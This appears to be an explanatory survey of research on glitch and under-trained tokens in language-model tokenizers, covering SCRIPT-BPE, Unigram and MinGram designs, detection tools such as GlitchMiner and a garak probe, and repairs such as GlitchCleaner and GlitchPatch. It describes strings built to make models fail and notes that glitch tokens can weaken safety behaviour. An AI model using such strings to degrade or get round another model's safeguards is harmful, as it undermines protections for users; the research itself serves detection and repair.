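| Encoding and pre-tokenization | Partial-character tokens, unrestricted | Partial-character tokens, restricted | Tokens per character, unrestricted | Tokens per character, restricted |
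|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, GPT-4 rule | 1,678 | 209 | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| Bytes, GPT-4o rule | 5,193 | 183 | 0.282 | 0.280 |
| SCRIPT, own rule | 6,048 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.289 |
| SCRIPT, GPT-4o rule | 8,062 | 0 | 0.284 | 0.280 |

The restriction on merges accounts for the improvement, since without it SCRIPT produced more partial-character tokens than bytes did. The restriction also shortened the encoded text slightly, so developers could adopt it without losing efficiency. The roughly 200 partial tokens that remain with bytes are presumably intermediate steps in building a single character, which byte-level BPE cannot avoid when a character has three or four bytes. The average of 5,193 is somewhat misleading because the Thai tokenizer alone contributes about two-thirds of it.

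Land and Arnett did not train any language models, so they could not show that models with SCRIPT-BPE malfunction less. The scheme may also have its own rare tokens, such as the block token for Anatolian hieroglyphs, which few texts would contain.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) found evidence that partial characters do cause failures. They presented their paper, *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, at EMNLP in 2025. They built short strings in which two tokens meet in the middle of a character. In "サーミ能", for example, the first token contains "サー" and two bytes of "ミ", and the second contains the last byte of "ミ" and "能". They chose strings that mix writing systems, so that the model had probably never seen the two tokens together.

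To rule out ordinary under-training, they ranked each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and used only tokens from the better-trained half. For comparison, they paired complete tokens of similar rank. A string counted as a failure only if the model could not repeat it under any of four prompts. They tested 100 strings per model, or 71 for Mistral-Nemo. In a further test, they split the original strings at character boundaries before giving them to the model.

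| Model | Partial-character pairs that failed | Complete-token pairs that failed | Original strings that failed after re-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The re-splitting test changes the tokens while keeping the text the same. Re-splitting greatly reduced failures in Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, even though their tokenizers never produce the resulting sequences and the models had to copy more tokens. Strange text alone therefore cannot explain most of these two models' failures. Command R did slightly worse after re-splitting, and Jang and colleagues could not establish why.

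Their results also show that the 2024 survey's indicators, which rate one token at a time, cannot detect pairs of well-trained tokens that fail when they appear together. Jang and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete tokens out of the vocabulary and name Land and Arnett's restricted merges as one way to do it.

Other researchers have since worked on the same problem. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) describes a scheme that represents many characters with two initial units instead of three bytes. Joining two units takes one merge, while joining three bytes takes two, the first of which creates a partial character. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) bases all the tokenizers it compares on SCRIPT encoding.

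### Unigram tokenizers and fewer rare tokens

Restricting merges doesn't prevent fragments like " TheNitrome", which consist of whole characters. They stay in the vocabulary because BPE only adds entries and never removes them. The main alternative, Unigram, starts with many more entries than it needs and removes most of them. Land and Bartolo had noted that models with Unigram vocabularies might give quite different results.

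Unigram assigns a probability to each token and scores a way of splitting a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

*P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>k</sub>*) = *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) · *p*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) · … · *p*(*x<sub>k</sub>*)

The tokenizer chooses the split with the highest score. Suppose " practitioner" has a probability of 1 in 100,000, " practition" 1 in 1,000,000 and "er" 1 in 100. The whole word scores 1 in 100,000, while the two-part split scores 1 in 100 million. The training program weights the possible splits by their scores to estimate how often it would use each token, then updates the probabilities. " practition" gets almost no use, so removing it would hardly change how well the vocabulary fits the text. The program deletes such entries and repeats the process until the vocabulary is small enough.

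Developers have mostly avoided Unigram, partly because it is hard to implement. By late 2025 Land had moved to the AI company Writer, where he studied the algorithm with Yuval Pinter of Ben-Gurion University. In *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?* (2025), they explained the reference program step by step and found that several of its compute-heavy settings hardly matter. For example, changing the number of probability estimation rounds from one to five made no consistent difference.

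They also tested a simpler procedure, Flat Score Pruning, which deletes the tokens with the lowest probabilities instead of estimating the effect of each deletion. With 32,768 learned tokens, it encoded their training texts in an average of 53.7 million tokens per language, compared with 53.8 million for BPE and 54.0 million for standard Unigram. It split English words at 51% of their meaningful boundaries, fewer than standard Unigram (61%) but more than BPE (19%).

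Land and Pinter did not train language models or count under-trained tokens. Land did both in *MinGram* (2026), which introduces a tokenizer design that combines BPE and Unigram. MinGram first builds a BPE vocabulary 15% larger than needed. It then encodes the training text with as few tokens as possible, using Unigram scores only to break ties, and deletes the entries with the lowest scores.

For the test, Land built English tokenizers from one collection of web text and trained small models on another. He counted a token as rare if it appeared less than once per ten million tokens of the model's training data. BPE produced 172 rare tokens, standard Unigram 24, and MinGram 9.

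BPE's rarest tokens were mostly fragments, such as "impse", " Entreprene" and " practition", the last of which was also in GPT-2's vocabulary. MinGram's were mostly complete words, including " propecia", " Cialis" and " pokies", probably from spam that was more common in the tokenizer's text than in the model's training data. Deleting little-used entries seems to remove most fragments, but it cannot correct for differences between the two datasets. A variant of MinGram that compresses text more tightly had 57 rare tokens, including two Russian words that never occurred in the model's training data.

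These counts are only a proxy, because Land did not check whether the models failed to repeat the rare tokens. He did find that models with MinGram predicted text slightly better than models with BPE, at 0.7123 bits per byte against 0.7138, where lower is better. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, give a reason to be cautious about such small differences. An untrained model that considers every token equally likely has a score of

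bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log<sub>2</sub>(vocabulary size)

so at a given vocabulary size, a tokenizer that needs fewer tokens has an advantage before the model has learned anything. MinGram needs about 0.9% fewer tokens than BPE for English, while its lead in bits per byte is only 0.2%. This advantage cannot be the whole explanation, since PathPiece, a tokenizer that compresses English even more than MinGram, had a worse score. The rare-token counts do not depend on bits per byte, so this objection does not affect them.

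## Detection, repair and disputed cases from 2024 to 2026

Land designed his newer tokenizers to leave fewer neglected tokens, but they can't help models that are already trained. Other researchers have tried to find and repair glitch tokens in existing models, and several build on *Fishing for Magikarp*. They often begin with its filter, which removes the vocabulary entries that no prompt can test. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) set aside 229 of the 32,000 entries in the chat version of Llama 2 7B this way, 224 of them unreachable.

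Researchers also use the magikarp package to compare tokenizers. *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) uses it as the main measure of a tokenizer's effect on a trained model. The paper studies tokenizers for computer code, where one software project can fill a vocabulary with its own names. "PHPFHIR", for example, became a token within the first 5,000 merges although it occurred in only one project. One of the paper's BPE variants ranks pairs by *F* · log *R* instead of by frequency *F* alone, where *R* is the number of projects that contain the pair. Because log 1 = 0, a pair from a single project scores zero however often it occurs. This resembles Land and Bartolo's suggestion to limit the influence of any one document. In small models trained for the study, such changes substantially reduced the number of under-trained tokens.

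Some tools still rely on old lists of glitch tokens. The scanner garak, which tests language models for weaknesses, has a glitch-token probe that prompts a model to repeat strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitrome" and " practition". These strings are specific to the GPT-2-era tokenizer, so a newer model that passes may still fail on rare tokens in its own vocabulary. The probe is off by default.

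### Spelling and length tests in GlitchHunter

A month before Land and Bartolo posted their paper, Li, Liu and colleagues proposed a broader test in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024). They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. The models used three tokenizers with 182,517 entries in total, and the tests flagged 7,895 tokens.

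Many of these were probably not under-trained. GPT-3.5 misspelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", for example, although the word must have been common in its training data. A model receives such a word as a single ID number and has to learn its letters indirectly, so it can misspell a word whose meaning it has learned. The glitch tokens that Li and colleagues found also made up 2.1% to 3.4% of all tokens on average in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Tokens that common in everyday text are unlikely to have been rare in training.

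Testing every token took the group more than a week for a typical model, so they built a faster program, GlitchHunter. It relies on their observation that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. The program links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the network into clusters, and checks which clusters contain glitch tokens. It then repeats the process with only those clusters until nothing changes. In the group's own evaluation, GlitchHunter needed 73% fewer queries than an exhaustive search and found 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

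### GlitchMiner's search for uncertainty

GlitchMiner looks for tokens that make a model unsure what to print. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, which they presented at the AI conference AAAI, measure this uncertainty by entropy. After a prompt to repeat token *t*, the model gives each possible next token *v* a probability *p*(*v*), and the entropy is

*H*(*t*) = −Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

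If the model gives one next token a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log 2, about 0.69, and with a hundred equally likely tokens it is about 4.61.

Computing this for every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary. GlitchMiner instead starts from one token *c* and considers its 32 nearest neighbours in embedding space. It estimates the entropy of each neighbour from the gradient, which describes how the entropy changes as the embedding moves:

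*H*(*t*) ≈ *H*(*c*) + ∇*H*(*c*) · (*e<sub>t</sub>* − *e<sub>c</sub>*)

The estimate is accurate only over short distances, so the search stays among neighbouring tokens. GlitchMiner tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and repeats from there.

Wu and colleagues' GlitchMiner counts a token as a glitch if some other token is the most probable on all three of its repetition prompts. This criterion is easier to meet than Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold, since a token with a probability of 30% could meet the first but not the second. The table gives the average number of glitch tokens each method found in ten models, judged by GlitchMiner's criterion.

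| Method | Among the first 1,000 candidates | Among the first 2,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchMiner | 612 | 980 |
| Land and Bartolo's indicator | 554 | 886 |
| GlitchHunter | 41 | 83 |

Land and Bartolo's simpler method found more glitch tokens than GlitchMiner in two cases. On Llama 3.1 8B it found 664 among the first 1,000 candidates, against GlitchMiner's 568, and on Qwen2.5 7B it found 1,893 among the first 2,000, against 1,839. Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B account for almost four-fifths of GlitchMiner's average lead over the first 2,000 candidates. On Llama 2, GlitchMiner found 532 glitch tokens against 186. The two methods were close on most of the other models.

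The comparison may also understate how well the older method works. Wu and colleagues describe it as a search for small norms, but Land and Bartolo use cosine distance for models with tied embeddings, such as Gemma 2. Their indicator takes less compute, because GlitchMiner has to run the model throughout its search.

### High norms in gpt-oss

In September 2025, Lennart Finke used the embeddings of gpt-oss to look for tokens that GPT-5 might mishandle. OpenAI had recently released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights that use the same tokenizer as GPT-4o and GPT-5.

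About 936 tokens had norms close to 2. Most of them were reserved placeholders or bytes that valid UTF-8 never contains, so the norm indicator worked as expected for unused tokens. But many strange strings had norms of around 200, not far below the highest values for English tokens, such as 244 for " code". These strange strings included Chinese phrases from lottery, gambling and adult websites.

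Finke took the Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked several models to translate each one and name its language, four times per token. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. The larger gpt-oss model got 26 wrong every time. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, was always right, so the strings were not too obscure to translate.

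Finke argued that the tokens GPT-5 could translate must have appeared in training, and that the others probably had not. But weight decay should have shrunk the norms of absent tokens, as it did for the placeholders, and Finke had no firm explanation for why this had not happened.

Commenters on LessWrong objected to reading so much into the norms. One said that many factors affect an embedding's norm and only controlled experiments could separate them. The commenter also noted that the argument from weight decay assumes that OpenAI applied decay to the embeddings and did not tie them, which Finke had not established. The second objection matters less for the 936 low-norm tokens, because rows that never receive an update will have similar norms whether they shrink together or keep their starting values. It matters more for Finke's suggestion that one could estimate the number of training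 steps from how far those norms had fallen.

Later measurements on other models suggest that a token's norm is a much better indicator of whether the token appeared in training than of how often it appeared. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared norms in four open models with token frequencies in 540 megabytes of public text. In all four models, the 13 bytes that never appear in valid UTF-8 had far smaller norms than ordinary tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median norm was 0.23 for padding rows and 0.93 for ordinary tokens.

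Among tokens that appeared in Qwen3.8-27B's training data, the norm varied much less. The median rose from 0.78 to 1.11 as tokens became about 30,000 times more common, then fell slightly for the most frequent ones. In two of the other models, the decline began at lower frequencies. Zhang and colleagues used those two models' norms to estimate how common certain bytes were, and the estimates were 50 to 60 times too low.

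A very low norm is therefore still good evidence that a token in an untied model has had little training, but a high norm does not show that the model can use the token correctly. Land and Bartolo's method would probably miss the gpt-oss spam tokens, because it prompts the model only with the 2% of tokens that have the lowest norms. Even if the method had included the spam tokens, some might have passed, because it tests whether the model can repeat a token, whereas Finke tested translation.

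### Repair with GlitchCleaner and GlitchPatch

Repair matters for safety as well as accuracy. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that glitch tokens can weaken a model's safety behaviour and that repairing them reduces this effect.

GlitchCleaner repairs a model with a small add-on. Fan and colleagues found that glitch tokens and normal tokens produce the most different internal activity in a model's later layers, especially in the parts that process each token separately. They attach extra weights to those parts, so that a weight matrix *W* becomes

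*W*′ = *W* + *λ*(*α*/*r*)*AB*

The researchers train the thin matrices *A* and *B* on prompts containing glitch tokens, paired with the correct answers. The scaling factor *α* is fixed, and *r* sets how thin the matrices are. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and *r* is 4, *A* and *B* together hold 32,768 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. The add-on increases the model's total number of weights by less than 0.1%.

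The switch *λ* is 1 if the input contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so inputs without one go through the original model. In the group's own tests, GlitchCleaner repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens on average.

The more tokens count as glitches, the less often the add-on stays off. Suppose 2% of the tokens in ordinary text were on the list, roughly the share that Li and colleagues reported for theirs. If these tokens occurred independently of one another, a 100-token prompt would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>) of containing at least one, so the add-on would be active for most prompts of that length or longer.

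*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) changes only the model's input, replacing the ID of a glitch token with the IDs of ordinary tokens that spell exactly the same text. One example is "fortawesome", a name connected with a library of icons. When the name is a single token, the model describes a game about building forts, but it correctly describes the icon library if a user writes "fort awesome" with a space, which the tokenizer turns into ordinary tokens. Replacing the glitch token's ID also leads to a relevant answer.

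Deleting the merge that creates the glitch token would be simpler, but other words may need that merge. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token and also a step in building "Infrastructure". Without the merge, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model no longer passes the tests on that word. Deleting the final merge of every glitch token in this model repaired 41% of them but broke 6.5% of the normal tokens. Because there are far more normal tokens, the share of glitch tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

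GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and makes its replacements afterwards. For each glitch token, it looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same text, ranks them with a quick estimate, and tests up to eight in full. It scores each sequence on 12 prompts:

*U* = *N*<sub>fix</sub>/12 − 2*N*<sub>reg</sub>/*m*<sub>+</sub> − 0.02Δ/8

*N*<sub>fix</sub> is the number of failed prompts that now succeed, *N*<sub>reg</sub> the number of successful prompts that now fail, *m*<sub>+</sub> the number that succeeded originally, and Δ the number of added tokens. Suppose a glitch token originally passed 4 of the 12 prompts, and a sequence of three tokens repairs 6 of the others. Its score is 6/12 − 0.005 = 0.495. If the sequence also broke 1 of the 4 successful prompts, its score would fall to −0.005, below the minimum of 0.05. The best sequence must then pass four further prompts before GlitchPatch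 adopts it.

On ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average. When Tang and colleagues ran GlitchCleaner on the same models, it repaired 70.7%, less than in its developers' own tests. GlitchPatch harmed no normal token because, by design, it never replaces a normal token's ID. A more informative test used questions about normal tokens next to a glitch token, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

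The benefit was smaller in more realistic tasks. Tang and colleagues tested five models on factual questions, exact copying and code completion with inputs that contained glitch tokens, and GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. The method cannot replace 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, mostly short pieces or single bytes, because no sequence of normal tokens spells the same text. Developers must also rebuild the list of replacements whenever they change the model's weights or tokenizer. Building it took up to about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

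### How common glitch tokens are

*GlitchPatch* classifies 11.9% to 19.5% of each model's vocabulary as glitch tokens, while Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% as under-trained. Three groups tested Llama 2 7B, and their results show how strongly these figures depend on the criterion. The last two rows are for the chat version.

| Study | A token counts if | Tokens tested | Tokens counted | Share of vocabulary |
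|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | its probability is below 1% on all three repetition prompts | Most suspicious 2% | 20 | 0.06% |
| Wu and colleagues | another token is more probable on all three repetition prompts | First 2,000 candidates | 532 | 1.7% |
| Fan and colleagues | the answer to one repetition prompt is wrong | 31,771 | 4,743 | 14.8% |

GlitchPatch uses GlitchHunter's three tasks (repetition, spelling and length) and counts a token as a glitch if the model fails any one of them. The spelling and length tasks account for part of its high figures, but the repetition task alone would still flag about 7% to 10% of each vocabulary, many times the share Land and Bartolo reported.

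Land and Bartolo's 2% cut-off explains little of the remaining gap, because they confirmed only 0.39% of tokens when they tested OLMo v1.7's whole vocabulary. The strictness of the repetition test probably matters more. GlitchPatch counts a token if the model fails to copy it exactly in response to a single prompt, whereas Land and Bartolo require the model to give the token almost no probability on three prompts. GlitchPatch also tests partial UTF-8 tokens, which they exclude. Its total for Qwen3.8-27B includes the 243 padding rows that Zhang and colleagues used as examples of untrained embeddings.

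Tang and colleagues reasonably argue that failures on the length task do not simply reflect a general inability to count characters, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it. A model's overall skill still affects the results, however. Llama 3.1 has the same vocabulary in both sizes they tested, yet they counted 17.2% of it as glitch tokens in the 8-billion-parameter version and 12.4% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Their figure measures how many tokens a model gets wrong in at least one simple task, while Land and Bartolo's measures how many it has barely learned to produce.

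### Claude Opus 5 and unfinished text

Some behaviour that researchers attribute to glitch tokens may have a different cause. *GlitchPatch* cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a current model with glitch tokens, based on *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a 2026 LessWrong post by Hruss. Hruss found that the words "see the below", followed by a dividing line, made the model produce long, strange texts, including what looked like other people's messages. When asked about the text, Claude replied that it had come from the user. Hruss concluded that the model was treating the prompt as unfinished and continuing it, and a commenter suggested that it was confused about who was speaking.

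A blogger tested Claude Opus 5 with more than 1,300 calls in July 2026 and described the results in Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- - -"*. A message of three hyphens, which marks a dividing line in the text format Markdown, produced replies averaging 1,326 tokens, often whole stories or essays. When sent two hyphens, which have no such meaning, the model correctly replied that the message looked empty. The HTML code for a dividing line did not trigger the long replies either.

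These differences alone would not rule out a bad token, since each string may have its own token. But several unrelated Markdown symbols had the same effect, and so did unfinished headings made of ordinary words. When a message ended with "layout: post", some replies began with "_id" or "_title", extending the last word to "post_id" or "post_title". The model had evidently read the word correctly, whereas a glitch token usually causes a model to misread or lose the text.

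The strongest evidence comes from changing the context while keeping the message the same. Without any introductory instructions, the model responded to three hyphens with an invented document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. After Austin's Nerdy Things added a line telling the model that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it invented no documents in 24 attempts. With the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and the model's separate reasoning step off, it still invented a document in 9 of 12 attempts. The instruction had to make clear that a conversation was taking place, which suggests that the model did not correctly identify where the user's message ended.
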